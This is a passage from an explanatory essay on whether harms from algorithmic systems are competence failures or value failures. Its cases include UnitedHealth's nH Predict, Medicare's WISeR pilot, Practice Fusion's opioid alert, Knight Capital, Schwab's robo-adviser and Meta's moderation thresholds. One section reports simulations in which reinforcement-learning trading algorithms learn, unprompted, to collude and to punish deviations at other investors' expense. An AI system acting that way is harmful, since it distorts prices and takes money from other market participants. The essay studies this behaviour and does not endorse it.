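Insurers have their own interest in billing levels. HCC Buddy reports that in October 2025 Cigna began automatically reducing many claims at the two highest levels by one level unless the notes clearly supported them. This catches some inflated bills, but it also makes doctors whose bills were right prove it. Better scribes would make the notes more accurate, but they wouldn't change how either side prefers to resolve doubtful cases.

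### A forecast of need and a preference for denial

Insurers also use algorithms when they decide how long to pay for care. UnitedHealth's nH Predict forecasts how many days a patient will need in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. Patients and their heirs sued in 2023, alleging that the company relied on nH Predict instead of doctors' judgment to deny care. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run, so a longer stay cost UnitedHealth money.

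Suppose nH Predict forecasts 20 days of care for a patient who turns out to need 26, and UnitedHealth stops paying after 20. If the company would have paid for all 26 days had it known they were needed, this is a competence failure that a better forecast would prevent. A better forecast would not help if the company knew the patient needed 26 days and stopped paying anyway, which would be a value failure.

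According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news outlet STAT described internal documents showing that managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the forecast. For a 20-day forecast, 1 percent is less than five hours, and no forecast of recovery is that precise. If half of similar patients need 14 days and half need 26, a forecast of 20 matches the average but is six days off for every patient. A manager who applied the goal to each patient would be treating a rough estimate as a limit. If the goal applied only to the average across many patients, staff could still give the slower ones more time.

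If staff readily ended coverage early for patients who recovered faster than forecast but rarely extended it for those who recovered more slowly, the pattern would suggest a preference for saving money, because forecasting errors alone would not produce it.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides anything. Its subsidiary Optum told Becker's that the tool is a guide for families and care providers, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of each plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it adopted the system in 2019. That increase could reflect forecasts that were too short, a harsher policy, or better detection of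 stays that patients did not need.

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth may not determine whether the problem was nH Predict's inaccurate forecasts or the company's aims. The surviving claims concern UnitedHealth's contractual promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the coverage decisions, so the plaintiffs could win even if every forecast was right. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents about the goals of nH Predict, the savings it expected when it bought the software's developer, naviHealth, and the incentives of the staff who recommended care. The company does not have to hand over the software's data, rules or source code, so the plaintiffs will get evidence about the company's aims but much less about the accuracy of the forecasts.

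No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict replaced doctors' decisions. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota set a new September deadline for expert evidence on whether the plaintiffs may sue as a class. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that the two sides were still arguing in August over a claim that members had overpaid for their insurance.

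### Paying contractors for refusals

Medicare's WISeR pilot, which began in 2026, makes the financial incentive explicit. It covers selected services in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. Technology companies use AI to help check whether a treatment meets Medicare's criteria before the patient receives it or before Medicare pays for it.

*WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, sets out how the companies earn money. A company may receive a payment when it refuses a request that fails the criteria. To calculate the payment, CMS starts with the average cost of the service in the region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the quality of the company's work. A company that refuses a bill after treatment earns a share of the spending averted, but it earns nothing for approvals under this formula.

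A version of the threshold rule shows what this rewards. Let f be the fee for a refusal, p the chance that the request meets the criteria, and a the chance that a wrongful refusal is overturned, which cancels the fee. Let k be the average penalty for a wrongful refusal, including any deduction for poor quality. Leaving aside the cost of the review, a refusal pays when

(1 − p) × f + p × ((1 − a) × f − k) > 0,

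which simplifies to

p < f / (a × f + k).

Suppose the fee is $200 and one wrongful refusal in ten is overturned. With no penalty, the right-hand side is 10. Since p cannot exceed 1, refusing always pays, even when the company knows the request is valid. If appeals overturned every wrongful refusal, the company would lose only the fee, so refusing would still pay whenever it had any doubt that the request was valid. With one in ten overturned, the average penalty would have to be $380, nearly twice the fee, to make refusal pay only when a request is more likely than not to fail the criteria.

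A better predictor would help a company that wanted to apply the criteria faithfully, but it would not remove this incentive. To counter it, CMS requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal, audits decisions, and can cut payments or end a contract for inaccuracy. Doctors can also resubmit a request as often as they like, and the company bears the cost of each review but gets at most one payment per patient for a given service. These measures all raise k, but whether they raise it enough depends on how often CMS finds wrongful refusals and what it does about them.

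CMS (2025) also stresses that the pilot does not change what Medicare covers. In Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS to add prior authorization for traditional Medicare services*, Abe Sutton, who directs the agency's innovation centre, defended the pilot by saying that low-value treatments can harm patients as well as waste money. Reed Smith's *CMS launches WISeR Model to target waste* explains that traditional Medicare has the opposite bias because it pays doctors for each service, which may encourage treatment that patients don't need. A pilot that reduced needless treatment without blocking valid requests would be an improvement by the patients' own standard.

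Federal Budget IQ reports that CMS plans to monitor hospitalizations, adverse events and deaths, which could reveal whether refusals are hurting people. The total effect may be small at first. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* points out that skin substitutes account for most of the spending on the affected services, and that much of the growth in spending comes from rising prices, which prior authorization can't directly change.

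### An alert designed to sell opioids

Practice Fusion gave doctors free patient-records software and earned money from drug companies that sponsored alerts inside it. The alerts followed fixed rules and were much simpler than an AI system, but the company's emails record its aims in unusual detail. In January 2020, the US Department of Justice announced in *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* that the company had admitted taking nearly $1 million from an opioid maker to create an alert that would increase prescriptions.

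The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true, describes how the two companies designed the alert. They had discussed software to screen patients for a history of substance abuse, but instead built an alert to increase sales of extended-release opioids, which carry a higher risk of overdose. Practice Fusion estimated that the alert would bring the drug maker 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in revenue. An employee told colleagues to leave the return on investment out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person.

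The alert prompted doctors to record patients' pain and plan its treatment. The menu of treatments listed opioids, including extended-release ones, alongside physical therapy and milder drugs. Federal guidelines published in March 2016 recommended that doctors prefer other treatments for chronic pain, and begin with immediate-release drugs if they prescribed opioids. Staff at both companies read the guidelines while designing the alert but did not follow them.

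The alert went live that July and appeared about 230 million times before it ended in spring 2019. Doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. This comparison alone doesn't show how many prescriptions the alert caused, because doctors who treat more pain would see it more often.

By the standard of the medical guidelines, Practice Fusion's software was a value failure. The drug maker gained sales and Practice Fusion gained its fee, while patients bore the risk. More accurate software would have identified patients in pain more reliably, but it would then have shown their doctors the same menu. It could also have identified patients at risk of addiction, but the companies had already dropped that idea.

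Practice Fusion had several chances to correct it. In December 2016 it presented data to the drug maker showing that only 39 percent of patients on extended-release opioids reported less pain, the worst result of any treatment it compared. Patients with stubborn pain may be more likely to get these drugs, so the figure doesn't prove that the drugs work less well, but it gave the companies a reason to reconsider. At the same meeting, a lawyer for the drug maker raised doubts and considered pausing the programme. The programme continued, and the material Practice Fusion supplied for the legal review did not explain the commercial purpose.

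The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020) records that Practice Fusion did not disclose the scheme even after prosecutors demanded documents, and repeatedly told them it had found nothing troubling. Its conduct changed only in 2019, when prosecutors said they were ready to bring charges, and it then promptly removed the sponsored alerts.

### How much an operator's response reveals

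Optum and Practice Fusion both eventually acted to correct the harm, but only Optum's response suggests that the harm was a mistake. An operator who wanted a result will usually be slower to give it up than one who caused it by accident. How much slower depends on the pressure to change and what the operator would lose by changing. The table illustrates this with invented probabilities, and each row starts from even odds between a mistake and a preference.

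| Situation | Chance of a fix if a mistake | Chance of a fix if a preference | Odds of a mistake after a fix | Odds of a mistake after no fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap fix, little pressure | 80% | 10% | 8 to 1 | 1 to 4.5 |
| Cheap fix, threat of prosecution | 95% | 90% | About even | 1 to 2 |
| Expensive fix, little pressure | 30% | 5% | 6 to 1 | 1 to 1.4 |

Optum's case is closest to the first row, although a critical study in a leading journal is a form of pressure, and repeating an analysis takes less work than changing a product that hospitals already use. Practice Fusion was in the second row when it removed its alerts, so the removal is almost no evidence of what the company had wanted. Its earlier inaction is much stronger evidence, because taking one item off a menu would have taken very little engineering work, and the company left the item there after reading the guidelines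 and seeing its own data.

The third row shows why leaving a harm in place is weak evidence of a value failure when the fix is expensive. A small hospital may know that its software picks the wrong patients but be unable to afford a replacement, and spending the money on nurses instead might even do more for total welfare. The expense can also be the disputed benefit itself, as when patients want an insurer to pay for longer stays. Optum belongs to UnitedHealth, so the same corporate group worked on a fix for the spending proxy and has fought the lawsuit over nH Predict. Choosing different patients for a fixed number of places costs an insurer little, while paying for longer stays costs it a great deal. A company protecting its revenue would be expected to respond differently to the two criticisms, but so would one that sincerely believes the first was right and the second is wrong.

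The organization that responds may also not be the one that made the choice. The health-technology company Allscripts bought Practice Fusion in 2018 and said that the conduct predated the purchase, according to KFF Health News' *Health Tech Company Resolves Allegations It Helped Set Up System*. The alert was designed before the purchase but stayed live until the following spring. Correcting one problem also doesn't guarantee that a company will correct the next. Prosecutors alleged in the Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations* (2022) that the company had not given its outside overseer adequate access to information and witnesses. Practice Fusion denied breaking the agreement and paid a $200,000 fine to settle the dispute.

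Telling an operator about a harm can also change what kind of failure it is. If a hospital learns that its software passes over sicker patients and decides against a cheap fix, ignorance no longer explains the harm. The hospital's competence failure has become a value failure, even though the software is making the same choices as before.

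## Trading and investment software

In August 2012 the trading software of Knight Capital, a US broker, acted in a way nobody had intended, and Knight bore most of the cost. The incident is one of the clearest examples of a competence failure in finance. It differs from the case of Practice Fusion's opioid alert, which worked as its designers intended and harmed other people.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

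Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, a mistake in installing software cost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the mistake back to 2003.

Knight used a program called SMARS to break customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. Its Power Peg feature kept sending small orders until a counter showed that it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on August 1. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the switch that had activated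 Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and nobody checked the work.

When orders arrived on August 1, seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth server, the switch activated Power Peg, which could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own.

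Knight wanted to fill each order once, and a more careful firm with the same aim would have done so. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but nobody had designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them. The unwanted shares then piled up in an account with a $2 million limit that no automatic control enforced.

The SEC's case was about Knight's missing safeguards, and how much a firm spends on safeguards depends partly on whose losses it counts. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10 percent, so some other traders got worse prices and some got better ones. The SEC requires brokers to control the risks they create for other traders as well as for themselves, since a broker that counted only its own losses might spend too little on safeguards. But having a second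 technician check the installation would have cost almost nothing compared with the $460 million Knight lost, so Knight had ample selfish reason to do it.

### Advice that corrects investors' mistakes

Robo-advisers, which are programs that choose investments for a client, can correct mistakes that people make with their own money. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) studied the introduction of one that builds portfolios around each investor's holdings and preferences. The program reduced, but did not eliminate, three common biases among the people who adopted it: the disposition effect (selling investments that have gained and keeping those that have lost), trend chasing (buying whatever has recently risen), and the rank effect (selling one's best and worst performers and neglecting the ones in between).

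In the 2018 working paper, D'Acunto and colleagues found that the tool helped people who had held fewer than five stocks. Their portfolios became more diversified, fluctuated less and performed better. Investors who were already well diversified benefited much less.

Most of these mistakes look like competence failures, because the tool gave investors better returns at lower risk, which they presumably wanted. But some investors may have had other aims. For example, someone who holds three stocks because they enjoy following those companies loses something when software replaces them with forty stocks. Even before adopting the tool, its users had more money, traded more and earned better risk-adjusted returns than other investors, so the results may not carry over to people who would never have signed up.

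### The cash in Schwab's portfolios

An operator can also build its own interests into a robo-adviser. Charles Schwab launched Schwab Intelligent Portfolios in 2015 and advertised it as having no advisory fee and no hidden fees. The service kept part of each client's money in cash, which Schwab moved to its own bank and lent out. Schwab kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid to clients. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab's data showed that under most market conditions, holding this cash would make clients less money for the same risk. Schwab did not tell clients this between March 2015 and November 2018.

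Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million, made up of a $135 million penalty and about $52 million in returned profits and interest, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. In *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC* (2022), Charles Schwab defended the product as a way for investors to avoid an advisory fee in return for letting Schwab hold some of their money in cash. It also argued that cash is part of any sound investment strategy, and said "we do not hide the fact that our firm generates revenue".

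Some cash may well suit a cautious client, and a more skilled program might have chosen a better amount. But the SEC's enforcement director said the amount depended on how much money Schwab wanted to make. If so, better forecasts of share and bond prices would not have reduced it, and the excess cash was a value failure, judged by the client's financial interest.

A client who knew the cost might still accept it as the price of the service. Suppose the cash lowers the return on a $100,000 portfolio by 0.4 percentage points, or $400 a year. Vanguard's advice service, the subject of *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*, charged at most 0.30 percent, or $300 on the same portfolio. A client can compare the two only if Schwab discloses the $400, because the loss would take far too long to detect from the portfolio's returns. Suppose luck typically makes those returns differ from a comparable portfolio's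 by 2 points a year. Averaged over n years, that difference shrinks to about 2/√n points, so it would take about 100 years to fall to 0.2 points, half the shortfall caused by the cash.

### Hiring a skilled agent with different aims

People often do well to hire someone whose aims differ from their own. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues work out when this is rational. The answer depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its aims match those of the person delegating, and the range of options open to it (its "reach").

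In one example, Alice may open a box that is equally likely to contain −$400 (a loss), $25, $100 or $225. The average is −$12.50, so on her own she leaves the box shut. Bob can first look into another box, which contains one of the three amounts that Alice's box does not, so he can rule that amount out. Unlike Alice, though, Bob values money by its square root, so he treats $225 as 15, $100 as 10, $25 as 5 and a loss of $400 as −20.

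If Bob shared Alice's aims, he would open her box only after finding the −$400 in the other one, because hers would then have to contain a gain. With his own aims, he also opens it after finding the $25. Her box could then contain −$400, $100 or $225, which average −$25. But Bob values these amounts at −20, 10 and 15, which add up to 5, so he opens the box.

| Who decides | Opens Alice's box after finding | Alice's average result |
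|---|---|---|
| Alice | Never opens it | $0 |
| An agent with Bob's knowledge and Alice's aims | −$400 | $29.17 |
| Bob | −$400 or $25 | $22.92 |
| Bob, for a $10 fee | −$400 or $25 | $12.92 |

Bob's knowledge is worth $29.17 to Alice, and his different aims cost her $6.25, so she should hire him at any fee below $22.92. Herrmann and colleagues set the fee at $50 and mistakenly conclude that she should still hire him. Even if Bob charges only when he opens the box, the outcomes listed in the extended version of *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* give Alice an average loss of about $2. The paper also wrongly describes Bob as risk-averse. He values gains and losses by their square roots, which shrinks the large loss more than the smaller gains and makes him more willing to take risks than Alice.

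Extra knowledge does not always make up for different aims. In another of their examples, the box contains −5, 3 or 8, and Alice averages 2 by always opening it. An agent with Bob's knowledge and Alice's aims would average 2.33. But Bob's payoff from an open box is here either 4 more or 3 less than Alice's. When he acts on his own payoffs, her average falls to 1.92, so she does better without him even if he charges nothing.

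The same calculation shows who should use a robo-adviser like Schwab's. Giving up $400 makes sense for someone who holds three stocks and would gain $1,500 a year from proper diversification, but not for someone who is already well diversified and would gain only $200.

Handing over every possible decision is much harder to justify. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, Alice can rationally do this only if she would agree with Bob's ranking of the options once she learned what he believes and wants. If they would still disagree about two options, she should not let him choose between them. A Schwab client, for example, might still disagree with Schwab about whether to hold cash in Schwab's bank or an equally safe investment that pays more.

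Reach can matter as much as skill or aims. In a third example, Alice and Bob have identical beliefs and aims, but Bob has access to two more boxes with good contents, which raises the average result from 0.67 to 1.90. Greater reach can also make things worse, as when Knight's software made 4 million unwanted trades in 45 minutes, which no human trader there could have done.

These calculations assume ideal reasoners with stable aims and count only Alice's gains and losses. It is still rational for her to use her trading software if it makes money at other investors' expense.

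### Trading algorithms that learn to hold back

Algorithms can learn to make money in this way without anyone asking them to. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which trading algorithms earned more than they would have under competition. Nobody had programmed the algorithms to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

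In each round of the simulation, traders buy and sell a short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire, which then pays out its true value. In the main version, two algorithms know this value in advance, as a hedge fund with good research might. "Noise traders" buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the value, such as needing cash. Other investors, such as pension funds that want to hedge a risk, ignore news and buy more when the price is below its usual level. A market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders of the algorithms and the noise traders, without knowing who placed which.

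An informed trader who buys more earns a profit on more shares but also pushes up the price. Suppose the asset is worth $24 more than its usual price, and the price rises by $1 for every 1,000 shares the two algorithms buy.

| Shares bought | Price rise | Profit per share | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 each | $16 | $8 | $64,000 each |
| 6,000 each | $12 | $12 | $72,000 each |
| 9,000 and 6,000 | $15 | $9 | $81,000 and $54,000 |

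The top row shows the competitive outcome, because when each algorithm buys 8,000 shares, neither can gain by changing only its own order. In a cartel, each would buy only 6,000 and earn more, but either could earn even more by buying 9,000 while the other stayed at 6,000.

Dou and colleagues measure collusion by how far profits rise from the competitive level towards that of a perfect cartel:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit).

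If both algorithms in the invented example earned $70,000, Δ would be 0.75.

The algorithms use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with an estimate, Q, of the long-run profit from every order size in every situation. A situation consists of the previous price, the previous true value and the current true value. After each round, the algorithm updates one entry in its table:

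new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + ρ × highest Q in the next situation).

Here α is the weight given to the latest experience, and ρ is the value of profit one round later compared with profit now. Dou and colleagues set α at 0.01 and ρ at 0.95. The algorithm chooses many of its orders at random at first, and later almost always chooses the order with the highest Q. Dou and colleagues ran each market 1,000 times, stopping a run only when no algorithm had changed its strategy for a million rounds.

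Average profits were between the competitive and cartel levels for every amount of noise trading tested. Collusion was strongest when noise trading was either very low or very high, because the algorithms come to collude in two different ways.

### Learned punishment

When there is little noise trading and many investors ignore the news, the price reveals how heavily the algorithms traded. If big news moves the price only moderately, both held back, while a large move means at least one did not. The algorithms learned to hold back after moderate moves and to trade heavily after large ones. Heavy trading works as a punishment because it reduces both algorithms' profits.

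In the invented example, an algorithm that buys 9,000 shares while its rival buys 6,000 gains $9,000 once. If two rounds of competition follow, it loses $8,000 in each. Those losses count as about $14,800 when ρ is 0.95, which makes cheating unprofitable, but only $6,000 when ρ is 0.5, which makes it profitable.

The algorithms do not need to understand any of this. Early on, heavy orders look profitable because the rival is trading at random. Once both algorithms trade heavily, profits fall, and they lower their estimates of what heavy orders earn. Through occasional experiments, they then learn that holding back earns more after a moderate price move. When both hold back, price moves stay moderate, so they keep holding back. After a large move, trading heavily remains the better choice.

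Dou and colleagues tested this explanation by interfering with the trained algorithms. When they forced one algorithm to trade more heavily for one round, both traded heavily and earned less than usual in the next round, then reacted more weakly in the round after. They also disturbed the price with outside orders. An order equal to 0.25 percent of an algorithm's usual trade produced no reaction on average, while orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent all produced about the same amount of heavy trading, as one would expect if punishment begins at a threshold. Finally, they removed the previous price from the algorithms' inputs, and Δ fell from about 0.75 to zero. A record of trades could not have established the explanation, since many others fit the same behaviour.

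### Timidity learned from bad luck

When noise trading is heavy, the price reveals little about what a rival did. In these markets, the researchers forced one algorithm to trade heavily, and the other did not react. Yet in normal trading, both still traded less aggressively and earned more than they would have under competition.

The cause is an error in learning. The algorithm corrects overestimates of what bold orders earn, but its underestimates tend to last. Suppose a bold order earns 10 on average but can easily earn 60 more or 60 less by chance, while a cautious order reliably earns 8. The algorithm starts with correct estimates and gives each new result a weight of 10 percent. After an unlucky bold order, its estimate for bold orders falls to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. That is below 8, so it stops placing them and rarely gets the results that would correct the estimate. After a lucky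 one, the estimate rises to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 70 = 16, so it keeps placing bold orders, and their results bring the estimate back down.

Dou and colleagues call this form of collusion "artificial stupidity", to distinguish it from collusion through learned punishment, which they call "artificial intelligence". Each algorithm serves its owner badly, because the owner would earn more if that algorithm alone traded more boldly. But when both algorithms make the same mistake, both owners earn more than they would under competition.

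### What better learning would change

Prices become less accurate either way. In the invented example, the price is $8 below the asset's true value when algorithms compete and $12 below under a cartel. Dou and colleagues found that stronger collusion was associated with less informative prices, larger pricing errors and less liquid markets, in which it is harder to trade without moving the price.

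Better learning should remove the timidity, since an algorithm that correctly estimated what bold orders earn would place them. Dou and colleagues prove that prices in these markets carry too little information for learned punishment to replace it. By the standard of accurate prices, the timidity is therefore a competence failure. It may be difficult to remove in practice. A lower α reduces the bias by averaging over more experience, but it also slows learning. Dou and colleagues consider the bias a general feature of reinforcement learning, and they found collusion across a broad range of learning settings.

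Learned punishment gets worse as the algorithms become more capable. When Dou and colleagues gave them a longer history of prices or information about past orders, collusion became stronger and profits rose. Reducing ρ, which makes the algorithms' aim more short-sighted, weakened this collusion but had little effect on timidity. Because ρ is part of the aim that an owner gives the algorithm, these results are good evidence that learned punishment is a value failure.

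The label still fits awkwardly. The algorithm aims to make money for its owner, as any trader does, and that aim does less damage in a more crowded market. In the simulations, collusion weakened as the number of algorithms approached nine. An owner may never have wanted collusion or even known about it, whereas in Schwab's case somebody decided how much cash to hold.

Rules that treat both kinds of collusion alike could backfire. Limiting an algorithm's memory might prevent it from learning to punish, but Dou and colleagues warn that this could also make it trade more timidly.

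### Real markets and the law

Dou and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, and it does not test for collusion in real trades. Human traders have done something similar. Dou and colleagues cite, among other evidence, 1994 work by William Christie and Paul Schultz on why Nasdaq dealers avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar. When dealers quote only even eighths, the gap between their buying and selling prices cannot fall below 25 cents.

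Some of the conditions for collusion between trading algorithms already exist. The SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, and leading hedge funds are adopting AI for trading. But the simulated algorithms needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle into stable behaviour. At one round per millisecond, that would take between less than a day and more than eight years of trading. Firms can train their algorithms faster in simulated markets, but algorithms trained against different simulated rivals might not collude when they trade against each other.

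US antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent, and these algorithms have neither. *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) therefore rejects the word "collusion", since to collude is to have a secret agreement. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by behaviour. Traders collude if they earn more than they would under competition and each could gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. The objection is stronger for timidity, where the algorithms do not respond to each other at all, and Dou and colleagues accept that some earlier researchers might not call it collusion. Prices are less accurate whether or not the behaviour counts as collusion.

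In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised a related concern, that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. An investigator who suspected collusion would have trouble proving it from trading records, because a trader who holds back may only be trying not to move the price. The simulations suggest that a better method would be to run a firm's algorithm in an artificial market, force a rival to trade heavily, and see whether the algorithm retaliates.

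### Profits at other traders' expense

The algorithms profit at the expense of whoever trades against them. In the simulation with little noise trading, each algorithm earned about 54 per round on average, and the investors who ignored the news lost about 108. With heavy noise trading, the algorithms earned the same amount, while those investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. The market maker roughly broke even in both simulations.

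Collusion accounts for only a small part of these losses, because informed traders who compete with each other still make money from uninformed ones. In the market with little noise, collusion raised the algorithms' profits by about 10 percent, or about 10 of the 108.

How much harm this does depends on the reference standard. By the standard of total welfare, a transfer from a pension fund to a hedge fund may not matter much in itself, and the harm comes mainly from less accurate prices and costlier trading. For the pension fund's members, the transfer is also a loss. By the hedge fund's standard, nothing has gone wrong, because the algorithm is aligned with its operator, though not with society.

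The owners may eventually correct the timidity out of self-interest. A firm that fixes its algorithm can trade boldly while its rivals stay timid, and the simulations suggest that the rivals would not retaliate. If every firm did the same, each would earn less than before and prices would become more accurate. Self-interest would not correct learned punishment, because a firm whose algorithm deviates sets off a round of heavy trading and ends up worse off.

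## Content moderation and the choice of removal thresholds

Social media platforms publish the rules that their software enforces, unlike trading firms, which keep their algorithms secret. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would require more confidence before its software removed a post. Its later reports on mistaken removals and harmful posts provide rare evidence of what happens when a company raises its removal threshold.

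### Policy, classifier and threshold

An automated moderator has three parts. The platform writes a policy that defines what it forbids. A classifier, which is software trained on examples, scores each post for how likely it is to break the policy. The platform also sets a threshold, and the system removes posts that score above it. The policies can be long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in the policy of the small platform Bluesky, 9,400 in X's, 10,600 in TikTok's and 26,300 in Meta's.

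Any of the three parts can produce a wrong outcome. Two rulings by the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, show the difference between misreading a post and having a disputed policy. Both appear in the Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, a summary of 11 cases from April 2025. In one case, Meta removed a drag artist's video because it contained a banned slur. The artist was using the word about themselves, which Meta's policy allows, so a better reading of the video would have prevented the mistake.

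The other ruling concerned two posts that showed South Africa's apartheid-era flag. The Board found that they broke a rule against hateful ideologies, but a majority still wanted them left up because removal was not the least intrusive way to address the harm. A classifier that applied Meta's rule perfectly would have removed both posts, which the majority would have considered wrong. The minority disagreed with the majority, and a more accurate classifier could not have settled that dispute.

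The threshold matters even when nobody disputes the policy and the classifier is accurate. Suppose a post has a 70 percent chance of being a real threat. Under the threshold rule, the platform should remove it if a mistaken removal is no worse than a missed threat. If a mistaken removal is four times as bad, the threshold is 80 percent and the platform should leave the post up.

### Fewer mistakes of one kind

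Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the change in a video. Meta's filters had scanned for any policy violation, but would now focus on illegal content and the most serious violations. For lesser violations, Meta would act only after a user reported the post. It would also set its filters to require much higher confidence before removing anything. Zuckerberg called this "a tradeoff" and said that "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

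An invented example shows the trade-off. A classifier scores 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 break the rules.

| Threshold | Posts removed | Removed by mistake | Violating posts left up | Share of removals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 900 | 140 | 240 | 84% |
| 80% | 600 | 35 | 435 | 94% |
| 95% | 400 | 10 | 610 | 98% |

Raising the removal threshold from 50 to 80 percent cuts mistaken removals by three quarters but leaves 195 more violating posts online, nearly two for each mistaken removal avoided. The classifier is equally good at distinguishing violating posts from permitted ones in every row, and only a better classifier could reduce both errors at once.

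Meta reported a similar fall in mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of posts a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. By the end of March 2025, Meta had halved its mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75 percent.

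A fall in mistaken removals is weak evidence of better judgment if the platform also removes less, since a platform that removed nothing would make no such mistakes. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, removals fell from 7.4 million to 3.4 million for hateful conduct and from 7.9 million to 5.1 million for bullying and harassment.

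Precision, the share of removals that are correct, takes this into account. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), worldwide precision was above 90 percent on Facebook and above 87 percent on Instagram. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), it averaged about 91 and 92 percent, respectively. The estimate for December 2024 implies a precision between 80 and 90 percent, so precision has probably improved. But a higher threshold raises precision without any gain in skill, as the invented example shows.

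Meta added signals that made some classifiers more accurate, which is an improvement in skill. At the same time, it raised thresholds, required several layers of review for some removals, and switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes. To separate the contribution of skill, one would need to know what share of all violating posts Meta caught before and after these changes.

### What happened to harmful posts

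Meta instead publishes prevalence, the estimated share of all content views that are views of violating content. Prevalence stayed about the same for most types of violation. The clearest exception is violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
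| Spring 2025 | Higher | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Summer 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Spring 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence roughly tripled over the whole period, but the January change did not cause all of the increase. Reviewers began labelling the samples differently in the summer of 2025, and Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would use AI to help measure prevalence in later reports. The figures for spring 2025 are more informative, because Meta itself attributed that increase to its effort to reduce mistakes and then took further measures to limit the damage.

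Stable prevalence elsewhere is not strong evidence that the change did no harm. SMEX, a digital rights group, objects that Meta changed how it assesses violations such as hate speech when it changed its enforcement. If a policy stops forbidding an insult, posts containing that insult no longer count towards prevalence, even if people see them more often.

An outside count of comments aimed at US lawmakers avoids that problem. According to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, targeted expressions of hate rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000 after the change, and bullying and harassment rose from 15,700 to 39,900. Angrier politics or more comments overall could explain part of the increase, and lawmakers attract more abuse than most people.

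Facebook's figures for nudity and sexual activity look more like the result of a gain in skill. Prevalence fell from 0.10–0.11 percent in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08 percent in spring 2026, and Meta credits large language models that caught posts its older systems had missed. Overall precision did not fall. If Meta had simply lowered its threshold for nudity, it would have caught more violations but also made more mistakes, although an increase in one category might not show up in the overall average.

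Skill can also get worse by accident. In late 2025, a software bug briefly more than doubled Meta's mistaken removals.

### The arguments over the change

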